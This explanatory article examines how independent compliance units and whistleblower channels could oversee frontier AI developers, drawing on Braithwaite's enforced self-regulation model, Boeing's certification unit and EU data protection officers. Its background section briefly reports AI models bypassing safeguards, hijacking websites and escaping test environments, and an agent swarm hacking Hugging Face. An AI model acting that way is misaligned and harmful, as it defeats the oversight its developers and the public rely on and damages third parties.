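# Independent internal compliance units and whistleblower channels in AI companies

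## Background: self-regulation, AI companies and whistleblowers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do most of their own safety checking. Their employees test each model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft and advise on whether to release it. Compliance units and whistleblowers can pass what those employees learn to someone able to act on it. A compliance unit is a group of staff who check that the company follows its rules and who have some protection from the managers they check. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation. Both are older than the AI industry. The criminologist Braithwaite (1982) records in *Enforced Self-Regulation* that US rules have required a kind of compliance unit in drug-testing laboratories since 1978. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*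 (2026) counts more than fifty federal statutes that protect whistleblowers.

### What staff see and officials do not

An employee at a frontier developer can read raw test results, hear of a security lapse on the day it happens and sit in the meeting that sets a release date, but no government official sees all of this. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The cases included models bypassing safeguards, hijacking websites and escaping from the sealed environments in which staff test them. Many of the cases were not public.

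The number includes failed attempts and tests in which staff deliberately tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, and most of the cases had caused no known harm in the real world. A company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will also record many incidents even if the failure rate is low. But in September, most of the people who could tell the alarming cases from the harmless ones worked for the companies.

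Outsiders have sometimes learned of an incident first from its victim. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who help AI whistleblowers, write that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Outsiders also cannot confirm or dismiss concerns about models they have no access to. In November *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported such concerns, drawing on more than two dozen sources.

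The law closes part of the gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how US and European rules treat internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model inside the company. Users, independent researchers and competitors all produce evidence about how a model behaves when a company sells it, but they produce none about a model that only employees use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require developers to give officials confidential risk summaries but not the underlying test data, and neither law provides for an independent check of the summaries. A federal bill from the same year would let officials demand a company's code and models, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and they can get the information to decide that only by investigating.

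The US government has some insight into powerful models before their release. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2026 gives it 30 days to review them, PPC Land reported; an earlier draft had proposed 90. In June the government also used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they became available, according to Fortune (2026). However, the framework officials use to evaluate models is voluntary, and in August the White House declined to publish it. A review shortly before release also comes late, after months of training and perhaps internal use.

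None of this is unique to AI. Braithwaite, who drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives, described an Australian drug plant where the parent company's inspectors arrived unannounced twice a year, usually three at a time, and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. An American drug executive told Braithwaite that staff had instructions to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, but that the company's own inspectors "can ask anyone anything and expect an answer".

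### Three kinds of regulation

A government that knows less than the companies it oversees can send in more of its own inspectors, trust the companies, or have the companies' inspectors work under state supervision.

Under direct regulation, the state writes the rules and its officials check that companies follow them. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data. This lets officials assess the danger for themselves. Braithwaite objected that no state can afford enough inspectors to do this everywhere, and that a single rule for a whole industry tends to be too strict for some firms, too lax for others and slow to change.

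Under voluntary self-regulation, a company or an industry sets its own rules, and breaches carry no legal penalty. The leading AI example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). The accord calls for four layers of control, listed in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026): controls on the models themselves, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the rest. These layers look much like a compliance system on paper, but the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal requirement.

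Enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite proposed in 1982, sits between the two. A company writes its own rules, the state approves them and makes breaches punishable, and the company must police itself under state supervision. Part of this already existed in US coal mining, where mine operators could write their own plans for supporting the roof and a federal agency approved each plan. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a mine official was sentenced to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. But Braithwaite found no industry that fully combined such enforceable company rules with an internal compliance unit required and supervised by the state.

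The idea influenced theory more than practice. Scott's *The Regulatory State and Beyond* describes how Braithwaite and Ian Ayres argued in 1992 that governments should consider self-regulation, often with state oversight, before more intrusive rules. Governments have mostly adopted intrusive rules without trying self-regulation first.

### Why willingness is the weak point

Companies may well be better than governments at finding their own faults, but Braithwaite cautioned that they are "not necessarily more willing" to regulate themselves. He argued that a voluntary programme will stop violations that lose the company money and those that make no financial difference. It will even stop some profitable violations, where the company values the long-term habit of compliance, but recommendations that ask for more than this will commonly be ignored.

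For example, suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $100 million in staff, computing time and delay, and would cut the expected harm from its model by $500 million. Society as a whole would gain $400 million. But if only $50 million of that harm would have fallen on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, the safeguard would leave the developer $50 million worse off. Economists call the other $450 million an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the business.

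Competition weakens a company's incentive to pay for safeguards. A developer that holds back a model while its competitors release theirs may lose customers and investors, and the public benefits less because the competitors' models can carry the same danger. If every developer paid for the safeguard, none would fall behind, but no single company can make the others pay. A government could impose the same duty on all of them or fund inspections through taxes, whereas relying on voluntary action leaves the most careful company to bear the cost.

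The US government has so far relied on AI companies to regulate themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the accord made industry self-regulation the official response to a run of safety failures. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

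Events at OpenAI in 2026 fit Braithwaite's prediction. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report based on the messages. The emails show that the company had people able to spot the weakness, but not whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. Similar complaints have continued. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic accuse management of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to the summary in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic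 researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

Companies do sometimes accept the cost. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Both steps came after the Hugging Face attack had set off a worldwide argument, which suggests that outside pressure makes companies more willing to accept the cost. The European advertising industry is a longer-running case. Scott traces its system of private regulation to the early 1960s, when a widely read book had exposed the trade's techniques and damaged its credibility. Governments encouraged the system but also threatened to legislate. It has since won the trust of national governments and the European Commission.

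### Who does what

The safety team consists of the staff who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, design safeguards or advise on release. It normally answers to the company's managers, which is one reason not to assume that it is a compliance unit. The team works mainly from the safety framework, the published rules that set out which risks the developer tests for and what the developer must do before training, using or releasing a model. A framework is the nearest thing in AI to the company-written rules in Braithwaite's model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require an annual review of the framework, which the developer carries out itself.

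The board of directors sits above the managers and can overrule or replace the chief executive. A regulator is a public body outside the company with legal power to demand information and act on it. The United States has no single regulator for frontier AI, so a worried employee may first have to work out which official, if any, has the power to help.

### Three routes for bad news

Most bad news first goes up the management line, from an engineer to a manager to an executive. This route is quick and needs no special procedures, but warnings get weaker on the way. Braithwaite quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone on a car company that has retooled to build 500,000 cars. A test driver who finds that the car turns over too easily knows that senior managers will not welcome the news, so it reaches them in the vaguest terms or not at all. The two OpenAI employees avoided this problem and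 reached the top executives, but their warning failed because those executives also had a release date to meet.

An internal channel is a company's own route for reporting concerns outside the normal chain of command, such as an anonymous hotline or a designated board member. It lets an employee bypass a manager who is part of the problem. Its value depends on who reads the reports and whether the employee can expect to avoid retaliation. Retaliation is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. None of the accord's four layers, as Mascellino lists them, is a channel for individual employees.

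Employees can also take concerns outside the company, to a regulator, lawmakers or the public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a statement on X in September 2026 and told the New York City Council the next month that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). A regulator can keep a report confidential, whereas a public post may expose trade secrets or dangerous technical detail and cannot be taken back. AI company staff asked for more freedom to speak to outsiders in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, and the limits of that freedom are still disputed. Two days after signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, it said, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three say they do not believe they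 went beyond the mandates of their jobs.

### A standing duty and a personal choice

A compliance unit has a standing duty to look for problems in the company and report them, whether or not anyone suspects one. A whistleblower usually comes across a problem while doing other work, judges it serious and chooses to report it.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers it examined suffered retaliation. At least 90% were employees of the organisation at fault, at least 87% appeared to act partly from moral motives, and only 13% sought anonymity. All the cases concern people who did report, so they cannot show how many others saw the same things and stayed silent. A safety system that relied on whistleblowers alone would depend on whether someone willing to risk their career happened to learn of the problem.

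A compliance unit avoids this dependence on luck and courage, but it has other weaknesses. Managers can cut its budget or steer it away from awkward questions, and its members may come to share the managers' view of what counts as an acceptable risk. The staff it audits may also resent it. The production manager of one drug company's Guatemalan subsidiary told Braithwaite that the internal auditors from headquarters were "a pain in the ass".

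Some proposals include both compliance units and whistleblower channels because the two fail in different ways. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends a standing body inside each developer to oversee internal deployment and share information with selected outsiders. It also discusses whistleblower channels for threats that might still go undetected. In Braithwaite's model, the head of the compliance unit must tell the regulator whenever management rejects the unit's findings (an override report). If the unit never learns of a problem, or its head says nothing, the regulator hears of it only if another employee reports it.

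## How an independent compliance unit works in Braithwaite's model

Braithwaite built his model from practices he found in separate industries, such as the mines' state-approved plans and the drug companies' own inspectors. But a senior manager could still read an inspector's report and do nothing. Braithwaite included the override report to address that problem, and much of the rest of the model is meant to ensure that it is sent.

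### From the first rule to the override report

The process starts with a law requiring each company to write rules that fit its own plants and products, with a minimum standard set by the legislature. For coal mining, Braithwaite suggested that Congress could tell the mine safety agency to approve only rules expected to make mines safer than the existing statute did, or to run its approvals so that deaths and injuries halved by a set year. The agency could also require every company to match the record of the safest ones. US Steel had 3 lost-workday injuries for every 200,000 hours worked in its underground mines, while Westmoreland Coal had 21.

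Rules for one company can be more precise than rules for all companies. Accounting laws in most countries require something like "true and fair" accounts, and a company on trial can usually find an eminent accountant to defend whatever it did. If the company had written down its own accounting methods and the state had approved them, a prosecutor would only need to show that the company had departed from them.

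The agency either approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and citizens' groups can comment before it decides. The same process applies when a new danger appears. If researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, every company that uses it must write a stricter rule at once. The agency may spend a long time arguing with companies whose proposals are too weak, but the others will already be following their new rules. Under a single national regulation, every company would be waiting for the final text.

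The company then sets up and pays for a compliance unit, which does most of the inspecting. Insiders can run checks that officials cannot. One quality manager told Braithwaite that he suspected his laboratory staff of ignoring bad results. If a drug tested at 80% of its proper strength, he thought, they would assume the test was wrong and write down 100%. He slipped weak samples in among the ordinary ones to see whether anyone would report them, which government inspectors had no legal power to do.

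Government inspectors would spend most of their time checking that the company's compliance unit was independent and tough. One measure of toughness is how many rule-breakers the company has disciplined, and how severely. Companies can usually identify the culprits when they want to. Braithwaite concluded from his research that drug companies kept some records to allocate blame internally and others to obscure it from outsiders.

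When the unit finds a violation, it tells management to correct it and may recommend discipline for the people responsible. If management complies, the matter normally ends inside the company. If management lets the violation continue or refuses to discipline anyone, the compliance director must report this to the agency. A compliance director who fails to report commits a crime. Braithwaite also considered having the compliance director tell only the board or a committee of outside directors, but he thought both options were weaker.

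An override report helps the agency decide which companies to investigate. It also gives a prosecutor evidence that managers knew about the violation and points to insiders worth questioning under oath. But the duty to report covers only disagreements. Braithwaite intended that a company could break its rules a hundred times and report nothing, provided it corrected every breach. The agency also receives no reports from a company whose director never asks for anything difficult, and it can tell the two apart only by auditing the unit and making some inspections of its own.

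### The Kepone calculation

Braithwaite expected few disputes to reach the agency, because giving way to the director would usually harm managers less than the investigation, prosecution and bad publicity that would follow a refusal. His example was Allied Chemical's pollution of the James River with the pesticide Kepone. Kepone earned Allied only about $600,000 a year in profit, but the pollution eventually cost the company almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary efforts to make amends.

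These two figures are enough for an illustrative calculation, which is not Braithwaite's own. Suppose that each year the company decides whether to go on polluting, and that p is the chance that the authorities find out during that year. Then:

expected gain from another year of polluting = $600,000 − p × $30,000,000

The company gains on average only if p is below 2%, because one detection costs it fifty years of profit. At a 1% yearly chance of detection, it comes out $300,000 ahead on average. At 5%, it loses $900,000 on average. If an override report raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss is $26.4 million.

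The calculation treats the $30 million as fixed, although the bill would probably have been smaller if the pollution had stopped in its first year. But when detection is nearly certain, polluting loses money even with a much smaller bill, as long as that bill is much above one year's profit. The calculation also assumes that all the profit depended on polluting. If Allied could have made Kepone cleanly for slightly less profit, it gained less by polluting, and the threshold falls below 2%. The calculation also omits interest, inflation and penalties on individuals.

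The least realistic assumption is that the company was a single, well-informed decision-maker. Allied's chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke, and the managers who did know would not have paid the $30 million themselves. Braithwaite thought the threat of an override report would also deter these managers, because a prosecution would draw top management's attention to what they had done, and "their jobs would not long be secure".

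The override report also has a limit, because it raises the chance of detection without changing the penalty. If Kepone had earned $60 million a year and the bill had been the same, polluting would have been profitable even if detection were certain. The model therefore needs penalties that match the profits at stake, and Braithwaite listed how to set them among the questions he had not worked out.

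### The secrecy bargain

A compliance unit is useful only if it writes down what it finds, but its staff may hesitate to do so if the regulator will read everything they write. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem in 1978, when it issued rules on good laboratory practice after allegations that drug companies had replaced animals that fell ill during safety tests. The rules required every testing laboratory to have a Quality Assurance Unit, which Braithwaite thought was the requirement closest to his own idea. The unit monitors each study and reports to the study's director and to management. Managers cannot plead ignorance of a violation the unit has found, because not knowing about it is itself an offence.

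More than 100 comments on the draft rules objected to the units. Some said the cost would force small laboratories out of business, and others said the units would interfere with managers' right to organise their laboratories or with scientists' judgment. The FDA kept the requirement and said the gain in reliability justified any added cost, according to passages that the watchdog group POGO reproduced in its *Follow-up letter to CDRH Director Daniel Schultz*.

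The industry had more success in limiting the FDA's access to the units' reports. Companies argued that a unit would be less than frank if it knew that FDA officials would see its comments and that consumer groups could then obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. They said its reports would turn into public relations. The FDA accepted this and agreed that its inspectors would not routinely ask for a unit's findings or for records of the corrections it had recommended. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) confirmed that laboratories did not have to submit the reports either.

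The policy has lasted, and a guide from the FDA (2007) applies it to any company the agency regulates that has a written quality assurance programme. Its stated aim is audits that are "candid and meaningful". The FDA can still obtain the audit reports in litigation, with a warrant, or when it has a specific reason to investigate the sponsor of a clinical trial. It may also ask the company to certify in writing that it has carried out its audits and made any corrections needed.

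This protects frankness, but if a laboratory's managers ignore a damning report, the FDA will not routinely find out. Braithwaite proposed making the secrecy conditional. Routine reports would stay confidential as long as management followed the unit's advice. If management overruled the unit, the agency would learn of it from the override report. A company would have to correct its violations to keep its reports secret, and the unit could still write frankly about any problem that management was willing to fix.

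Braithwaite acknowledged that the bargain has a moral drawback, because the state agrees not to look at documents that may describe crimes. He still thought it reasonable because most of the offences would never come to light if the unit's staff were afraid to record them. The state would also keep its power to investigate independently and to prosecute any uncorrected violation it found, and a court could still order a company to hand over a report. Mine inspectors already worked in a similar way. Before each shift, a designated miner checked for hazards and recorded violations in a book. When government inspectors read the book, they penalised a violation only if it still existed.

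The FDA recently reversed its policy for medical device makers. Since 2 February 2026, its inspectors have been able to read these companies' internal audits, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation Frequently Asked Questions*. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) noted that the 2007 guide, which also covers the laboratories' units, was still on the agency's website and listed as current on 3 February. According to FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA’s Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (2026), it "remains to be seen" whether device makers will now put less detail in their audits. The new rule may finally test the prediction that won the argument in 1978, but the test will be imperfect because many American device makers were already showing these records to outside auditors who certify the companies against an international standard.

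### How the unit stays independent

The conditional secrecy does little good if managers can pressure the unit before it makes a finding. Braithwaite's interviews showed that when a drug is in short supply and large customers are threatening to go elsewhere, the marketing manager may press the quality manager to pass a batch that is almost good enough. A plant manager with a production target may do the same.

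The simplest protection is to have the compliance director report to the chief executive or to the board's audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the company's controls, and never to the heads of manufacturing or marketing. Some American drug companies went further by having the quality director make a written, signed decision on each batch, which only the company's president could overrule, also in writing. Braithwaite argued that a president would hardly ever do so, because a lost batch is a serious annoyance to the marketing manager but a small matter to the president, who would be taking a foolish personal risk if the drug then injured someone.

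That reasoning depends on the decision being small. The head of an AI company who is deciding whether to release a new flagship model has much more to gain from overruling the unit. The written record still matters, because it makes one person responsible, but it may not deter them.

In a company with several divisions, the inspectors in each division should answer mainly to their superiors in the compliance unit. Those superiors, not the head of the division, would hire and dismiss them and set their bonuses. The central unit should also control the divisional units' budgets. An inspector's career then depends on finding violations and getting them corrected, and a division head who dislikes the findings has fewer ways to retaliate.

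Information can also fail to reach anyone independent. Braithwaite praised an Exxon rule that required an executive who received a report of a violation to tell the person who reported it what the company had done in response. If that person got no answer, they had a duty to go directly to the board's audit committee.

The remaining protections involve the regulator. Compliance directors could be required to sign a quarterly declaration that management had corrected every violation the unit found and followed every recommendation for discipline, or that the director had reported any exceptions to the government. A director who claimed to have overlooked an override would then be admitting to having signed a false statement. Braithwaite suggested, more tentatively, that a company should tell the agency when it dismisses a compliance director, and why. Otherwise, managers could quietly replace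 a stubborn director with someone more agreeable.

He considered the criminal penalty the best guarantee. If the agency discovered a violation by other means, it would subpoena the unit's reports to see whether the director had known. Even a few prosecutions, he thought, would persuade directors to "put the company's head on the chopping block" instead of their own. He had no direct evidence for this, since no industry had such a duty. The closest case was the miners who checked for hazards before each shift. They regularly recorded serious violations, but he found no sign that the government had ever prosecuted any of them for leaving something out. Their record therefore suggests that insiders will report on their own company, at least where their workmates' lives are at stake, but not how much a threat of prosecution would add.

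### What changed in 1992

Ayres and Braithwaite revised the model in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) but kept the compliance unit, the override report and the criminal penalty. The 1982 article had already recommended a mix of enforced self-regulation, voluntary self-regulation and direct government regulation. The 1992 book arranged these in an enforcement pyramid, ordered by how far the state intervenes, with enforced self-regulation in the middle. A regulator starts with the least intrusive approach, such as voluntary self-regulation, and moves to a stricter one if the industry misbehaves. Companies then have a reason to make each step work, because the next one will be worse for them.

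The second change gave outsiders a larger role. In the 1982 version, citizens' groups could comment on a company's draft rules. In the 1992 version, public interest groups would also have a place on the compliance unit where feasible, as a trade union might on a workplace safety unit, and the agency would send them override reports. This was meant to guard against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. An agency that has grown friendly with a company might ignore an override report, but this would be harder if a union or consumer group had read it too.

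Ayres and Braithwaite would also let the state write default rules for any company that did not get its own rules approved. Small companies could accept the defaults to avoid the work of writing their own. The regulator could make the defaults strict so that a company wanting looser rules would have to justify them.

Ayres and Braithwaite were more cautious about cost than Braithwaite had been in his 1982 article. Making a company pay for its own inspectors saves the government money, but it may not save money for society as a whole. Government inspectors can be cheaper overall when the companies are small, or when much of an inspector's value comes from carrying good ideas from one company to the next. Nursing homes met both conditions, and Ayres and Braithwaite preferred that the state inspect them directly.

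Ayres and Braithwaite also saw a danger in the unit's powers. The US Constitution limits entrapment by the police, but a company's own inspectors can spike samples to catch their colleagues. A government might be tempted to use private inspectors to get around limits on its own officials, so they wanted laws to protect employees' rights.

According to Scott, later writers developed enforced self-regulation into the broader idea of meta-regulation, in which the state watches and steers how companies regulate themselves. The state must trust companies more but also verify more, which takes considerable expertise. A regulator that cannot judge a company's rules or the work of the company's inspectors cannot run Braithwaite's model, however well the company designs its compliance unit.

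### Objections and concessions

Readers of early drafts of the 1982 article worried most that a unit inside a company could never be independent, because its members might put loyalty to the firm first. Braithwaite thought this fear was somewhat overstated, because compliance staff in the drug companies he studied won prestige and promotion by finding and fixing problems. To show employees that the specifications were not negotiable, one quality director had rejected a batch that was slightly too strong, although the FDA would probably never have noticed. Braithwaite had seen many companies where the unit frequently won arguments against executives who wanted to put profit first.

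This evidence is useful, but it comes largely from interviews with senior executives, who had an interest in making their companies look well run. Drug makers also had a commercial reason to want strict inspectors, since a bad batch can injure customers and lead to lawsuits. A unit whose advice mainly protects people outside the company cannot count on the same support. Kepone was such a case, and Braithwaite's account of it does not include a unit that persuaded the company to follow its advice.

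Braithwaite conceded that no set of rules could make a unit fully independent. Managers who lose control of the reporting line can cut the unit's budget, and if they lose control of the budget too, they can refuse travel requests, move the inspectors to worse offices or keep reshuffling the staff. But he argued that chief executives are less powerful than they look because, like politicians, they cannot keep offending important groups whose help they will need later. He compared a coal company president trying to trim the safety staff to a university president trying to restructure the geography department. He thought a unit headed by a senior vice-president, or with direct access to outside directors, would seldom lose all its influence. This still allows for a unit to lose the arguments that matter most.

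Capture is a risk because the agency negotiates with one company at a time. National campaigners will fight a weak national pollution standard, but they may never hear about a lenient permit for a single factory. Braithwaite answered that local people sometimes care more than national campaigners. For example, miners' protests had led the mine safety agency to withdraw its approval of some roof plans. He also accepted that some limits are too important to negotiate locally. The maximum level of coal dust in a mine, for instance, should be the same everywhere, and a mine that cannot meet it should close.

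Braithwaite admitted that there was "no satisfactory answer" to the charge that companies would write loopholes into their own rules. A company's lawyers will always spend more time on the draft than the official who reviews it. The state could punish a company more severely for having no rules than for breaking them, but this would not stop the company from writing rules with loopholes. He suspected that short, specific rules would still be harder to evade than long, general ones, because when prosecutions fail, complexity is usually the reason. He left the question to future research.

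Approval can also fail without any trickery. Aviation authorities must approve an airline's plans for each new route, and Braithwaite blamed the crash of an Air New Zealand plane in Antarctica, with 257 people aboard, partly on poor scrutiny of an unusual route. Routine approvals need not take long. Reviewing most mine plans took officials a couple of days of work, although an innovative plan could take thirty.

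A strong override report could also make companies too cautious. The director risks prosecution for staying silent but faces no comparable risk for asking for too much, and managers may give way to avoid a public quarrel even when they believe they would win in court. Braithwaite listed this "over-compliance" as a drawback and offered no remedy. Ayres and Braithwaite later described it as a kind of capture in reverse, with the state controlling the company through its compliance director. Managers can still overrule the director, let the report go to the agency and argue their case, because an override report does not settle who was right.

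Braithwaite acknowledged that the model does not work for small firms. Below a certain size, a company cannot support a unit that is both competent and independent, so government inspectors would have to check the company directly. The company could still write its own rules, copy another company's from a public register or choose a standard set. Medium-sized companies might decide whether to join the system. Even the largest would face occasional government inspections to keep their compliance units alert.

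Regulators can also weaken the system by treating honest companies badly. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, told the FDA and recalled 1.2 million bottles. It treated the employee who had found the problem as something of a hero. The FDA then issued a press release that, according to the company's executives, gave the impression that the agency had found the contamination and forced the recall. They told Braithwaite they were terribly discouraged. Other companies could have concluded that reporting their own faults would earn them no credit.

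### Features of an independent compliance unit

A unit that meets the standard of the model, together with the regulator that supervises it, has these features:

1. **Enforceable rules.** The unit checks the company against written rules that a regulator has approved and can enforce.
2. **Freedom to inspect.** Its staff can examine any part of the company, without warning, and expect answers from anyone.
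3. **A high reporting line.** Its director answers to the chief executive or the board's audit committee, not to the managers whose work the unit checks.
4. **Control over careers.** The unit's own leaders decide the hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal of its staff.
5. **A protected budget.** The managers whose work the unit checks cannot cut its funds.
6. **Written overrides.** Only the chief executive can overrule the unit, and must do so in writing.
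7. **Override reports.** The director must tell the regulator when management rejects the unit's findings, and commits a crime by staying silent.
8. **Signed declarations.** Every quarter the director certifies that management has corrected each violation and acted on each recommendation for discipline, or that the regulator knows it has not.
9. **Notice of dismissal.** The company tells the regulator when it dismisses the director, and explains why.
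10. **Conditional secrecy.** The unit's routine reports stay confidential for as long as management follows its advice.
11. **Outside checks on the unit.** The regulator audits the unit's independence and toughness, and carries out some inspections of its own.

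## Compliance units required by law in other industries

The Quality Assurance Units in drug-testing laboratories were an early example of legally required compliance units. Three later examples resemble Braithwaite's model closely enough to test parts of it: the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the US government, the data protection officers that European privacy law requires, and the compliance functions of the largest online platforms. Investigators have examined Boeing most closely because 346 people died in two crashes of an aircraft its employees had helped certify.

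### Boeing's certification unit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must confirm that every new airliner meets its safety rules, and it leaves much of the work to the manufacturers' own employees. US law has allowed such delegation since the 1920s. Boeing has held its current authority, called an Organization Designation Authorization, since 2009. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts, according to the FAA's 2024 expert panel report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. While doing this work, they represent the FAA and must by law act independently of Boeing, which pays their salaries.

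Formally, a unit member has more power than Braithwaite's compliance director, because the member decides, with the government's authority, whether a design meets the rules. Other parts of the arrangement resemble his model. Under the US Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, Boeing must follow an FAA-approved procedures manual, and the FAA must audit the unit at least once every seven years. Boeing may not forbid unit members to contact FAA staff, but the statute gives members no general duty to tell the FAA when managers dispute their conclusions.

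Unit members are supposed to decide independently, so a manager who wants a different answer has to pressure them or bypass them and appeal to the FAA. Inquiries into the 737 MAX found evidence of both.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also found that the structure of the Boeing unit that did certification work for the FAA did not ensure its staff were independent enough.

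Boeing had known for some time that unit members felt pressure, because it had surveyed them in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, reports that more than 520 people took part. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four in five of these had experienced it more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both FAA representatives and Boeing's technical experts. When a committee member asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, answered that 97% of the employees surveyed understood the process for reporting undue pressure.

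The survey recorded perceptions, so it cannot show which certification decisions the pressure changed, if any. The committee found more direct evidence of Boeing's influence. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

### The 2020 ban on interference

Congress changed the system in December 2020. Boeing still chooses the unit's members, but since 2022 nobody new can join without the FAA's approval, which it must give or refuse within 30 days. Under the US Code, the FAA can also withdraw its approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. This gives the regulator more say over the unit's membership than the notice of dismissal that Braithwaite suggested.

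The same Act made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work, and made the supervisor personally liable for a civil penalty. Under the US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), a unit member must promptly report any interference to a designated office in the company. That office must investigate and send the FAA the results and a description of the company's response. This is aviation's closest equivalent to an override report, but it covers improper pressure on a person rather than disagreement about the aircraft, and the company handles it before the regulator does.

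The ban is also narrow. The statute covers only "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats or harassment, and the assignment of duties that conflict with certification work. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* summarised it more broadly, as covering undue pressure and the assignment of work unrelated to certification. Threatening an engineer for rejecting a part clearly breaks the law, but quietly giving the same engineer a poor pay rise eight months later probably does not, and would be hard to detect in any case.

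The expert panel found quiet punishment of this kind in 2024. Congress had ordered the review in the same Act, and the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. A reorganisation in 2021 had separated the administration of the unit from the design engineers and the business divisions. The panel concluded that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is temporarily laid off. Some unit members who had raised concerns described a change in their leaders' behaviour, or new assignments they had not asked for.

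The Boeing supervisors who controlled engineers' pay and careers also took part in the annual audit of the engineers' certification work. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. In Braithwaite's terms, Boeing had changed the unit's reporting line without fully transferring control over its members' careers.

The protections also made unit members and the engineers whose designs they checked hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and when such a conversation grew heated, some people took it for interference. A unit needs to advise colleagues as well as judge them, and fear of breaking the rule can discourage the advice. The panel recommended that Boeing make clear that unit members could mentor colleagues without breaking the rule.

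The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and promised to track each one, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The data protection officer

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection officer in public bodies and in companies whose main business involves monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale. Under Articles 37 to 39, the officer advises the company on privacy law, monitors its compliance and reports directly to the highest level of management. Management may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, and the company must provide the resources needed for them.

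The company appoints its data protection officer, who can be an employee or an outside contractor, and only has to send the regulator the officer's contact details. It may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. It can still do so for other reasons, and it can be hard to tell which reason was the real one. Germany therefore requires a serious cause for dismissing an officer whom the company was obliged to appoint. The engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer, citing a reorganisation, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. The court ruled in 2022 that member states could add this kind of protection.

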